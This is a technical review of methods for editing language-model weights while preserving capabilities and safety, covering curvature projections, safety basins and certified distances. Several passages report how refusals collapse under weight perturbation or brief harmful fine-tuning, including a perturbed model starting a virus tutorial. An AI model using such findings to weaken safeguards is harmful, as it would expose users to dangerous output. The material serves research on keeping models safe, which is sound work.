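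Suppose a model has two weights, and the capability loss L_cap has no slope at the starting point but has curvature 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The gradient of the edit loss is (0.6, 0.8). A full step against this gradient, −(0.6, 0.8), lowers the edit loss by 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, to first order, and raises the capability loss by ½(100 × 0.6² + 1 × 0.8²) = 18.32. If the developer deletes the first component, the step becomes −(0, 0.8), which lowers the edit loss by 0.64 and raises the capability loss by 0.32. If the developer instead shortened the full step until it also raised the capability loss by 0.32, the edit loss would fall by only 0.13.

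The example works well because most of the edit gradient lies along the flat direction. With an edit gradient of (1, 0), the same projection would delete the entire edit. So the method can work only if some directions that the capabilities don't depend on still affect the unwanted behaviour.

### From penalties to null spaces

An early version of the idea is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* for networks that learn one task after another. If θ holds the weights after the first task and L_B is the loss on the second, training minimises

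L_B(θ + Δ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i Δ_i².

Here F_i is the Fisher information for weight i, the average squared slope of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that weight. Near a minimum, it approximates the curvature along the weight. The penalty discourages changes to the weights, more strongly for those that matter more to the first task, and λ sets its overall strength.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the Fisher penalty to train networks on a series of digit-recognition tasks and on ten Atari games. On the digit tasks, penalising changes to all weights equally left the network too little freedom to learn new tasks, while the Fisher penalty let it learn them and remember the old ones. In a small replication under the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting, though learning was slightly slower.

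Changing only the weights that the Fisher estimate marks as unimportant does not guarantee that a network's performance is preserved. In one of the original experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a single game and added noise only to weights that, according to the estimate, had no effect on its output. The score should have stayed the same, but it fell as much as when they added noise to all the weights in inverse proportion to their estimated importance. They concluded that the estimate was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

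Null-space methods replace the springs with a hard restriction. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, apply one to factual edits, such as changing the answer to a question about a person. Within a transformer layer, a matrix W turns each input vector, or key, into an output vector. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys that arise when the model reads text about facts it should keep. If ΔK₀ = 0, then

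(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀,

so the layer's output for every one of those keys stays the same.

This guarantee doesn't rely on a Taylor expansion and holds for Δ of any size. It also extends to edits of several layers, because if the first edited layer's outputs stay the same, the next one receives the same inputs. The model's output on a new question also stays the same if the question's keys are linear combinations of the sampled ones.

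The difficulty is finding any edit that satisfies the condition. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, while a key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries. So many keys will usually span the whole space, which leaves only Δ = 0. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ, which measures how strongly the sampled keys use that direction, is at most τ = 0.01. For an edit confined to the free directions, this gives

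‖ΔK₀‖² ≤ τ‖Δ‖².

The preserved outputs can now change, and the limit on that change grows with the square of the edit's length. Facts outside the sample are even less protected. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the model's score on closely related facts that the edits should have left unchanged fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

The bound suggests that keeping edits short may matter more than the projection, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *FisherEdit*. At AlphaEdit's default threshold, only a few dozen directions counted as occupied, so the projection left most edits almost unchanged. Disabling it made little difference in most of the settings they tried, but weakening AlphaEdit's separate penalty on edit length made performance collapse. Lowering the threshold τ to block more directions protected related facts better, but the edits succeeded less often.

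Yang and colleagues propose returning to a Fisher penalty on each weight, computed from 1,000 MMLU questions. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method scored 75.7% on related facts, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit, and nearly all edits succeeded under both methods. The improvement is modest, but a soft penalty avoids the worst case in the two-weight example, where a projection deletes the whole edit.

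Leaks can also accumulate over repeated edits, because the bound grows with the square of the edits' combined length. *BetaEdit* (2026) attributes the failure of null-space methods over long series of edits to this kind of leakage. It restores an explicit penalty on changes to the preserved knowledge, which kept general capabilities largely intact for up to 10,000 edits.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed that general capabilities stayed stable for about 3,000 edits, but found that they declined after about 5,000. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU had dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits, even though the edits targeted only factual knowledge.

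### How CrispEdit measures curvature

AlphaEdit protects the output of a layer, which is stricter than necessary because that output can often change without affecting the model's predictions. CrispEdit, which Ikram and colleagues published in February 2026, uses the curvature of the capability loss instead. They prove that every edit in the exact null space of K₀ also lies in the null space of their curvature matrix. The converse need not hold, so CrispEdit should have more directions to work with. But the theorem compares exact null spaces, while both methods use approximate ones in practice, and AlphaEdit blocks very few directions at its default threshold.

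The simplest version of CrispEdit uses the Hessian H of the capability loss. In large networks, most of the curvature tends to lie in a few directions. An eigendecomposition of H finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by curvature, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ …. The developer chooses a fraction γ and removes the fewest top directions that together hold at least that share of the total curvature. For example, with curvatures of 80, 15, 4 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the method removes the first two. The remaining directions form the columns of a matrix U, and each training step multiplies the gradient of the edit loss by the projector P = UUᵀ.

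#### A constraint on predictions

The Hessian version assumes that the capability loss has no slope at the original weights. To avoid this assumption, Ikram and colleagues change the measure of damage. Let ℓ be the loss on one example, z₀ the original model's outputs and z the edited model's outputs. The Bregman divergence between them is

D = ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀)ᵀ(z − z₀).

D is the actual change in loss minus the change that the slope at z₀ predicts. Both D and its gradient are zero at the original weights, whether or not training had converged. Its second-order approximation, averaged over the capability set, is therefore ½ΔᵀGΔ, with no slope term. G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, is the average of JᵀH_zJ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and H_z is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs.

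For a language model with cross-entropy loss, D equals the KL divergence from the original model's predictions to the edited model's, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The correct answer cancels out of the formula. CrispEdit's constraint therefore limits how far the model's predictions on the capability set change, for better or worse, which isn't the same as limiting the loss:

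change in L_cap = average of D + average of ∇ℓ(z₀)ᵀ(z − z₀).

To first order in the weights, the last term is the slope term gᵀΔ from the local expansion. It can easily be the larger of the two. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.5, and an edit lowers this to 0.45. The KL divergence is only 0.005, but the loss on that question rises by 0.105. Such changes may cancel over many questions, and on average they do if each answer is right exactly as often as the model predicts. A developer who doesn't want to rely on this can compute gᵀΔ for the finished edit from a single gradient.

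Limiting how much predictions change is still useful. If the average KL divergence is at most ε, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any given next token changes by at most √(ε/2) on average. For ε = 0.005, this bound is 0.05, the same as the change in the yes-or-no example. But the constraint preserves bad predictions as well as good ones, so flattering replies in the capability set will work against the edit.

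#### Making the matrix small enough

CrispEdit edits five matrices in Llama-3-8B, each with about 59 million weights. The matrix G for just one of them would have 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries. Ikram and colleagues use Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and approximates its part of G by

G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S.

A is the average of aaᵀ over the layer's inputs a, and S is the average of bbᵀ, where b is the gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to the layer's outputs. The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A and S together have about 222 million entries, so they fit easily in memory. The approximation would be exact within a layer if a and b were independent, which is unlikely in a trained network. It also omits interactions between layers.

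With this approximation, every direction in a layer pairs an input direction with an output direction, and its curvature is the product of their eigenvalues. Suppose the input eigenvalues are 10 and 1, the output eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1, and the cutoff is 5. CrispEdit blocks the pairs with curvatures 100 and 10, and allows those with curvatures 1 and 0.1. The pair with curvature 1 includes the input direction with eigenvalue 10, but it is allowed because the model's predictions are insensitive to its output direction. AlphaEdit uses only the inputs, so it would have to block that input direction completely or leave it completely free.

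The projection itself takes the gradient Q for one matrix, rotates it into these directions, zeroes the blocked entries and rotates it back:

Q_proj = U_S((U_SᵀQU_A) ⊙ M)U_Aᵀ.

U_A and U_S hold the eigenvectors of A and S. M has a 1 for each allowed pair and a 0 for each blocked one, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. CrispEdit does not need to build the full projector, and the developer can reuse A and S for later edits.

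A sequential version, CrispEdit-Seq, handles edits that arrive in batches. After each batch it computes A and S for the new edits and averages them into the stored matrices. The next batch then avoids directions that matter to the original capabilities or to earlier edits, and the developer doesn't have to keep the earlier edit data.

Ikram and colleagues checked the approximations on an image classifier small enough to compute the full Hessian. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits and then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing. Projection with the Hessian gave the best combination of accuracy on the old and new tasks. The Gauss-Newton matrix came close and K-FAC followed it reasonably well, while a projection based only on layer inputs did worse. This supports the approximations, but the network was several orders of magnitude smaller than a language model.

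### Results on language models

The main experiment inserted 3,000 facts from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used samples of Wikipedia text as the capability set. The table's second column shows the share of edited questions for which the model gave the new answer in its own words after a short question-and-answer prompt. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and ARC-Challenge contains science questions.

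| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | New answer (%) | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 50.7 | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 48.7 | 43.0 | 50.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 76.0 |
| CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 53.6 | 52.0 | 74.0 |

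AlphaEdit lowered MMLU from 69.5 to 52.7 and GSM8K from 73.5 to 45.5. After CrispEdit, the two scores were 69.5 and 76.0, and more of the edits succeeded. CrispEdit took about four minutes, compared with more than seven hours for AlphaEdit. The AlphaEdit scores are hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' finding of no loss of general ability after 3,000 edits, or with Suresh and Hariharan's successful replication. The studies used different tests and settings, so whether AlphaEdit is safe up to 3,000 edits depends on how it is used and tested.

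CrispEdit lowered the mean score over the five benchmarks by only 0.4 points, from 64.2 to 63.8. But the ARC-Challenge score fell by 3 points, and a 2.5-point rise on GSM8K offset most of that drop in the mean. With 200 questions per benchmark, either change could be due to chance. CrispEdit-Seq lowered the mean by 0.7 points and the ARC-Challenge score by 6.

The results were worse on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After the same kind of edits with CrispEdit, the model's mean score fell from 54.2 to 47.5. IFEval dropped from 48.3 to 32.8 and ARC-Challenge from 52.0 to 42.0, while GSM8K rose slightly, from 58.0 to 58.5. A developer who had listed only arithmetic as a capability to preserve would have accepted this edit. Ikram and colleagues say the method retains base capabilities on this model too. That is fair only in comparison with editors such as AlphaEdit, which reduced the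 GSM8K score to 2.0.

#### How much capability data the method needs

Ikram and colleagues also varied the number of samples in the capability set, with γ fixed at 0.9.

| Capability samples | New answer (%) | IFEval | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 46.8 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| 50 | 69.8 | 68.3 | 53.0 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 52.0 | 75.0 |
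| 500 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 54.5 | 75.0 |
| 10,000 | 71.2 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 73.0 |
| 100,000 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 72.0 |

Fifty samples were enough to restore the original GSM8K score, although Wikipedia contains few worked arithmetic problems. This may be because much of the high curvature is in directions that the model uses for nearly all text, so a small sample of almost any text is enough to find them. This explanation fits *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), which analyses language models with the same K-FAC decomposition. The paper associates high curvature with parts of the weights that many examples share, and flat directions with memorised text.

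The same paper found that logical reasoning relied on components unlike those used for memorised text, but that arithmetic relied on more similar ones. Arithmetic may therefore depend on the directions in which CrispEdit allows edits, so an edit could damage it. The steady GSM8K scores are evidence against serious damage, but GSM8K consists of word problems with fairly simple calculations. An edited model might keep its score there and still get worse at multiplying long numbers.

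Once the sample size exceeds about 50, it matters less than the choice of γ. On ZsRE, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.99 cut the share of new answers from 80.5% to 37.8%. On CounterFact, another set of facts, lowering γ from 0.6 to 0.5 cut the GSM8K arithmetic score from 75.0 to 43.5. The mathematics did not identify the value of γ at which arithmetic would fail, so a developer has to find it by testing.

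#### Tests that supply the answer

Many earlier studies of factual edits used teacher-forced tests. The tester gives the model the correct answer up to some token and checks the model's prediction of the next one, repeating this for each token. In free-running tests, the model has to write the whole answer and stop by itself. Ikram and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the ZsRE edits.

| Share of edits that succeed (%) | Teacher-forced | Free-running, with a question-and-answer prompt | Free-running, question only |
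|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.1 | 46.8 | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.7 | 70.1 | 48.1 |
| CrispEdit | 99.1 | 80.5 | 57.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning and CrispEdit scored the same on a teacher-forced test, in which the tester supplies the answer, but very differently when the model had to write the answer itself. In one example, the fine-tuned model should have replied that a bird was an "endangered species", but it repeated those two words without stopping. The teacher-forced test couldn't detect this because it fixed the length of the answer in advance.

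CrispEdit's constraint has a similar weakness, because it uses next-token predictions on existing text. On text that the original model would write, KL divergences add up over the tokens. An average of 0.005 per token allows the probability of a single token to change by up to 0.05. Over 200 tokens the total is 1, which allows the probability of a whole answer to change by up to about 0.71, enough for large changes in behaviour. A developer who wants to preserve multi-step arithmetic needs a much smaller ε or tests in which the edited model generates its own answers.

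### The same projection in safety training

Factual edits are a convenient test case, but a chatbot's developer is more likely to want a change such as refusing dangerous requests more often. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEdit's projection to safety training. Its method, NSPO, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a second model scores them for safety, and training makes the safer replies more likely. Before each step, NSPO projects the gradient for each matrix away from the directions that the layer's inputs occupy on 1,000 samples of common-sense instructions, mathematics and code.

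| Measurement | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, SORRY-Bench (%) | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| Harmful replies, HarmBench (%) | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| MMLU (%) | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K (%) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| MATH, harder problems (%) | 27.6 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate on general instructions (%) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

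Harmful replies fell by about half on SORRY-Bench and almost disappeared on HarmBench. General scores barely changed, apart from a drop of 2.9 points on AlpacaEval for Llama. When Niu and colleagues trained without the projection, the models became safer but their general abilities suffered. Adding the usual remedy, a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, protected those abilities but removed much of the safety improvement.

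This is good evidence that the projection helps in a real safety edit, and the training data contained no general tasks that could have helped preserve the other skills. But GSM8K, one of the tests, also supplied the mathematics samples for the projection, so the arithmetic result is close to a best case. None of the 14 benchmarks measures wrongful refusal of harmless requests, the side effect a developer would most expect from this training.

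Niu and colleagues prove that a step in the exact null space leaves each layer's output unchanged on the sampled inputs, and that a small enough step doesn't make the safety objective worse. The second result holds even if the projection removes the whole gradient and the model learns nothing. As in AlphaEdit, the exact null space is too small to use, so NSPO treats directions with eigenvalues up to 0.0005 as part of it. Increasing the number of sampled inputs from 500 to 2,000 improved general scores but made safety worse, because each added input can only shrink the space available for safety training.

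### Where the guarantee ends

The tolerance ε appears in CrispEdit's constrained problem but not in its algorithm. The original constraint limits ½ΔᵀGΔ, and therefore how far the model may move in each direction. The projection blocks some directions and sets no limit on the distance in the others. If σ is the highest curvature among the remaining directions, ½ΔᵀGΔ can be as large as ½σ‖Δ‖². In the two-weight example, a move of 10 along the permitted direction gives a value of 50, which is higher than the value for the unprojected step. A developer could enforce ε by calculating ½ΔᵀGΔ for the finished edit and shortening the edit until the value is at most ε, but the shorter edit might no longer change the behaviour enough.

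Even then, the limit would apply only to the quadratic approximation at the original weights. In the image experiment, Ikram and colleagues recalculated the projector whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, but the published algorithm for single-batch edits to language models calculates it once. If the curvature changes early in training, later steps may follow directions that are no longer flat. This kind of drift also matters for safety training.

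The optimizer can also move the weights outside the permitted subspace. Ikram and colleagues train with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, and their algorithm appears to apply Adam after projecting the gradient. Suppose the blocked direction is (1, −1) and the projected gradient is (1, 1). If Adam halves the step for the second weight, the result is (1, 0.5), which has a component along the blocked direction. Projecting the final weight change instead of the gradient would prevent this.

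The most serious limitation is the capability data. Wikipedia articles contain hardly any requests that a chatbot should refuse, so the curvature measured on them is only indirect evidence about its safeguards. Adding some refusals to the dataset may not be enough, because G, like a pooled loss, is an average. If a skill makes up 1% of the data, a direction with curvature 100 for that skill and almost none for everything else has an average curvature of about 1. In the two-weight example, the projection could permit that direction, and the step of 0.8 along it would raise the average loss by 0.32 and the loss on the rare skill by about 32. A developer can prevent this by calculating a separate curvature matrix for each capability and removing the steep directions of all of them, but each added capability leaves fewer directions for the edit.

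## How far the weights can move before capabilities fail

Curvature methods restrict the directions in which an edit may move the weights, but most don't limit how far it may move them. A certified distance would set that limit as a number r such that the model keeps a capability after any weight change Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ r, whatever its direction. A developer would then need to check only the length of an edit. The search for such a number started from experiments in which researchers added random noise to a model's weights and recorded when its behaviour broke down.

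### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four open chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in random directions. They drew a random number for every weight, then rescaled these numbers so that in each layer they had the same overall length, as a vector, as the layer's weights. They multiplied the result by a coefficient α and added it to the weights, so an α of 0.1 moves each layer by 10% of its length. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the replies that contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

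For small α, the models refused about as reliably as before. Beyond a certain distance, their refusals collapsed abruptly, almost like a step function. Peng and colleagues called the region of stable refusals the safety basin. All four models had one, though the basins differed in width and depth. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion version. The basins had a similar shape with a second set of requests and a different way of judging the replies.

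*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the basin as the set of all weights at which harmful requests succeed no more often than a chosen threshold, and which are connected to the original model through other such weights. A connected set can be curved, like the zero-error curve w₁w₂ = 1, so an edit that moves the weights in a straight line can leave the basin along the way even if it ends inside it.

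Llama 2's replies show how much the direction of the weight change matters. At α = −0.25, the model correctly worked out that a company spending $8,000 in one year and half as much in the next spends $12,000 in total, but it also started to write a tutorial on creating computer viruses when asked. At α = +0.25, the same distance in the opposite direction, it refused to help with viruses but wrongly said that the arithmetic question lacked information. A developer who tested only refusals or only arithmetic would have missed one of these failures and preferred the model that had it.

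At α = ±0.5 both replies were nonsense, which was counted as harmful because it contained no refusal. The outer part of the "unsafe" region therefore includes models that can't give anyone a useful answer. Models nearer the basin are a real danger, because the text stayed fluent up to an α of about 0.4.

The basin also depends on the text the model reads. Peng and colleagues summarise the basin in a score called VISAGE, the percentage of harmful requests that fail, averaged over random moves of the weights. For one version of Mistral-7B, removing the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) cut the score from 74.1 to 20.8 without any change to the original weights. The success of prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards was very sensitive to small changes in the weights, and some models with weights close to Llama 2's resisted these prompts much better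 than Llama 2 itself.

VISAGE is a poor measure of how far an edit can move the weights. Its formula leaves out weight changes after which every harmful request succeeds, so a narrow basin with steep sides can score as high as a wide one. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work.

The basin also changes after an edit. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless instruction examples, and VISAGE fell from 78.5 to 57.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 67.7 to 52.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. When they chose examples with medium-sized gradients instead, it fell only to 65.5 and 59.3. A developer planning a series of edits therefore can't measure the basin once and divide its width among them.

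### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Peng and colleagues concluded that only safety has a basin, because scores in three MMLU subjects changed gradually instead of dropping suddenly. But they measured those scores on one model along one random direction. Chen, Dong and colleagues found basins for capabilities as well (*Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, 2025; published at a machine learning conference as *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, 2026).

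Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and other language models on general abilities and on specific ones, including mathematics, coding and safety. They found that pretraining creates a basin for basic capabilities, and that later fine-tuning creates basins inside it for the specific ones. As its weights move outward, a model can therefore lose its mathematical ability while still writing good general text. This is another reason to test arithmetic separately instead of relying on the loss on Wikipedia articles.

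Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of direction in which the weights can move. A random direction comes from adding independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every weight. Along most random directions, benchmark scores stay nearly constant up to some σ, within a region called the basin, and then collapse. A worst-case direction is chosen to damage performance as quickly as possible, and the landscape was consistently sharp along it. A fine-tuning direction runs from the original weights to the fine-tuned weights. They argue that harmless fine-tuning preserves earlier capabilities as long as it stays within the basin. Adversarial fine-tuning, which aims to break a model, moved the weights in nearly worst-case directions.

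The quadratic approximation shows why a random move can raise the loss far less than a worst-case move of the same length. On average, a random move raises the loss by half the squared distance times the average curvature over all directions. Suppose a model has a million weights, with curvature 100 in 100 directions and none in the rest. The average curvature is 0.01, so a random move of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.005. A move of the same length along one of the 100 curved directions raises it by 50.

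Chen and colleagues also found that larger models tolerate more noise. At a fixed noise level σ, the expected rise in loss is ½σ² times the total curvature, so adding weights makes a model more fragile unless they contribute little curvature. The same σ also moves a larger model's weights further, because the length of the noise is close to σ√d, where d is the number of weights. At σ = 0.003, this length is about 67 for a model with 500 million weights and 260 for one with 7.6 billion.

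Studies disagree about whether longer training lets the weights move further before capabilities fail. Chen and colleagues report that basins widen during training. But *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that noise of a fixed size raised perplexity more in models that had pretrained on more text. Fine-tuning small models with fixed settings showed the same trend. Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured, since a benchmark score can stay constant while perplexity rises.

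### Why scores stay flat while the loss rises

Many benchmarks make the model write its most probable token at each step, as Peng and colleagues did. The benchmark score doesn't change until another token becomes more probable than the right one. Suppose a model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.9, and an edit reduces this to 0.6. The loss per token rises by 0.41, but the right token is still the most probable, so the model writes the same answer. If a larger edit makes another token more probable than the right one, the answer changes at once.

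The loss responds to every change in probability, so it varies smoothly over the same region. The score can therefore stay flat even after the loss has risen far above the tolerance ε in the guarantee. This matters in use because chatbots often sample tokens according to their probabilities. Such a chatbot writes an exact ten-token answer 35% of the time when each correct token has probability 0.9, but only 0.6% of the time when each has probability 0.6.

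Refusals may fail more abruptly than knowledge as the weights move because a well-trained model responds to most harmful requests in much the same way, so a move that reverses one refusal is likely to reverse others. Exam questions vary more in how far the weights must move before the model gets them wrong, so errors would appear over a range of distances. This would explain the gradual decline in MMLU scores even if the underlying landscape were the same for both, though neither group of researchers tested this explanation.

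The number of test questions also limits what an unchanged score can show. If a model refuses all of 80 harmful requests drawn at random from some source, it could still answer up to 3.7% of the requests from that source, at 95% confidence. If an edit raised the rate of harmful replies from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the model would still have about a 45% chance of refusing all 80 requests.

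### What the random-direction test establishes

Chen and colleagues report, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged at σ = 0.01. They drew random directions independently, counted how many left the score unchanged, and used the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a lower limit on the true rate. This method rules out any rate that would make a count at least that high less than 1% likely.

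For example, if 90% of directions were harmless, the chance that 44 random ones would all be harmless is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. So if all 44 are harmless, the tester can claim with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions are. If one of them fails, the tester needs 64 directions in total. These numbers don't depend on how many weights the model has, so the test is practical even for very large models. It gives a sound statistical guarantee for a random move of the stated size.

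Developers choose the direction of a behaviour edit for its effect on behaviour, rather than moving the weights at random. They usually follow a gradient, which points in a direction that strongly affects the model. Peng and colleagues note that the expected absolute cosine between two random directions is √(2/(πn)) for n weights. For 7.6 billion weights this is about 0.000009, so almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to any given edit. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight moves such a model a total distance of about 870, but typically only 0.01 along the edit direction.

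Suppose that moving the weights 0.1 along one particular direction destroys the model's arithmetic. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 would move them that far along it only about once in 10²³ draws, because 0.1 is ten standard deviations. A tester using this noise would in practice never see the failure, but an edit of length 0.1 along that direction would still cause it. Even a test showing that 99.99% of random directions are harmless couldn't rule out such a direction.

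Peng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ten harmful examples. Llama 2 had the higher VISAGE score but still complied with 85% of harmful requests afterwards, compared with 89% for the other model.

### From random noise to every direction

Chen and colleagues use randomized smoothing to get from random directions to arbitrary ones. The technique became known as a defence for image classifiers, where the noise goes into the picture instead of the weights. Let q(θ) be the probability that a noisy copy of the model, θ + z, passes some test, such as keeping its safety score. Each entry of z is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If q(θ) is at least p, then for every edit Δ,

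q(θ + Δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The same bound holds when q is an average score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass rate.

The noisy copies form a cloud around θ, and a fraction p of the cloud lies in the region of weights that pass the test. The edit moves the centre of the cloud to θ + Δ. The formula comes from working out the largest fraction of the moved cloud that could fall outside that region.

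The region's shape is unknown, so the proof assumes the worst one. At any point, the ratio between the densities of the new and old clouds depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of Δ. Points furthest behind the original model lose the largest share of their density. The worst region is therefore everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to the edit. For this region to contain a fraction p of the old cloud, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) in front of θ. After the edit, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖ in front of the new centre. Dividing this distance by σ and applying Φ gives the bound.

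This theorem covers every direction, including the worst one, and needs no smoothness constant for the network. A tester can estimate p by sampling, so the only uncertainty is statistical. But the bound depends on the noise's size in a single direction, σ, not on its total length. Random noise moves the weights by about σ in each direction, and the certified distance is little more than that.

The theorem also concerns q, which describes noisy copies of the edited model, while the developer deploys one particular set of weights. That single point has zero probability under Gaussian noise, so q(θ + Δ) could be close to 1 even if the model failed at θ + Δ, provided it passed at almost every point around it. A limit on how fast the loss can change would rule out such an isolated failure, but would again require constants that nobody can establish for a large network.

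A developer could make the certificate apply by deploying the noisy model and drawing new noise for each answer. Any damage from the noise would then affect the answers users get. A better average score would still not guarantee the quality of any individual answer.

### The certified distance in numbers

Chen and colleagues consider the case σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The bound falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.0038, where ‖Δ‖/σ equals 1.28. Beyond that distance, the theorem no longer guarantees that half the noisy copies pass. At a distance of 0.01, it guarantees only that 2% do.

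The comparison with the size of the model is separate from the theorem, and Chen and colleagues do not report it. For 7.6 billion weights, noise with σ = 0.003 has a typical length of about 260, or 68,000 times the distance of 0.0038. Changing every weight by one millionth moves the weights a distance of 0.087, which is far outside the range in which the bound is useful.

Real fine-tuning runs also move the weights beyond the guaranteed region. Chen and colleagues found distances from 0.071 to 358.99, compared with a guaranteed distance of about 0.01. Even the shortest run went seven times as far as their figure allows, and 18 times as far as the limit for the case above. At a distance of 0.071, with σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the lower bound is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

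The paper's noise scales are inconsistent. In one passage, the safety score is constant only up to σ = 0.001 and the coding score is zero by 0.006, but in the statistical test, safety is unchanged at 0.01. An appendix also gives 0.03 where the main text gives 0.003. The same calculation with p = 0.9 shows that the conclusion about fine-tuning holds for all these values.

| Noise scale σ | Distance at which the bound falls to 0.5 | Typical length of the noise, 7.6 billion weights |
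|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0013 | 87 |
| 0.003 | 0.0038 | 260 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 870 |
| 0.03 | 0.038 | 2,600 |

Even the largest value is below 0.071. To reach a distance of 0.071 with p = 0.9, the model would have to keep its score at a σ of about 0.055, more than nine times the σ at which the coding score was already zero.

Testing more random directions extends the guaranteed distance only slightly. If 10,000 random directions all left the score unchanged at σ = 0.003, p would be at least 0.9995 with 99% confidence, and the bound would fall to 0.5 at a distance of 0.0099. A million successful tests would extend this only to about 0.013, because the distance grows with Φ⁻¹(p), which rises very slowly as more successful tests bring p closer to 1.

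Even small edits can exceed the certified distance of 0.0038. Shapira and colleagues zeroed only 1,000 weights to reduce sycophancy, but that edit stays within the distance only if the typical (root-mean-square) size of those weights is at most 0.00012. Rounding the weights can also move them too far. If the weights are around 0.02 in size, converting them from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changes each by roughly 0.00003. Over 7.6 billion weights, that adds up to a move of about 3, or 800 times the certified distance. Developers routinely make such conversions and usually see little change in performance.

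A developer who already knows Δ could concentrate the noise along it, with a standard deviation as large as the edit. The certificate would then cover a useful distance, but only along that line. Testing the edited model directly takes less work and gives information about the weights users will receive.

### Training for wider basins

Chen and colleagues argue that developers should make basins larger. At a fixed p, the certified distance grows in proportion to σ, and the bound applies even to adversarial fine-tuning. They also prove a link between robustness to changes in the weights and robustness to changes in the model's input. For example, suppose a single layer multiplies an input x by a matrix W. If the input changes by δ, the output changes by Wδ. Adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to W changes the output for the original input by the same amount. A layer that tolerates such changes to its weights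 therefore tolerates the corresponding changes to its input.

To widen the basin, they add Gaussian noise during training. Instead of minimising L(θ), the training minimises the average of L(θ + z) over the noise. At each step, it draws a new z, computes the gradient at θ + z and applies the update to θ. To second order,

average of L(θ + z) ≈ L(θ) + ½σ² × (total curvature),

so the method favours weights that have both a low loss and a low total curvature. With one draw per step, the extra computation is small.

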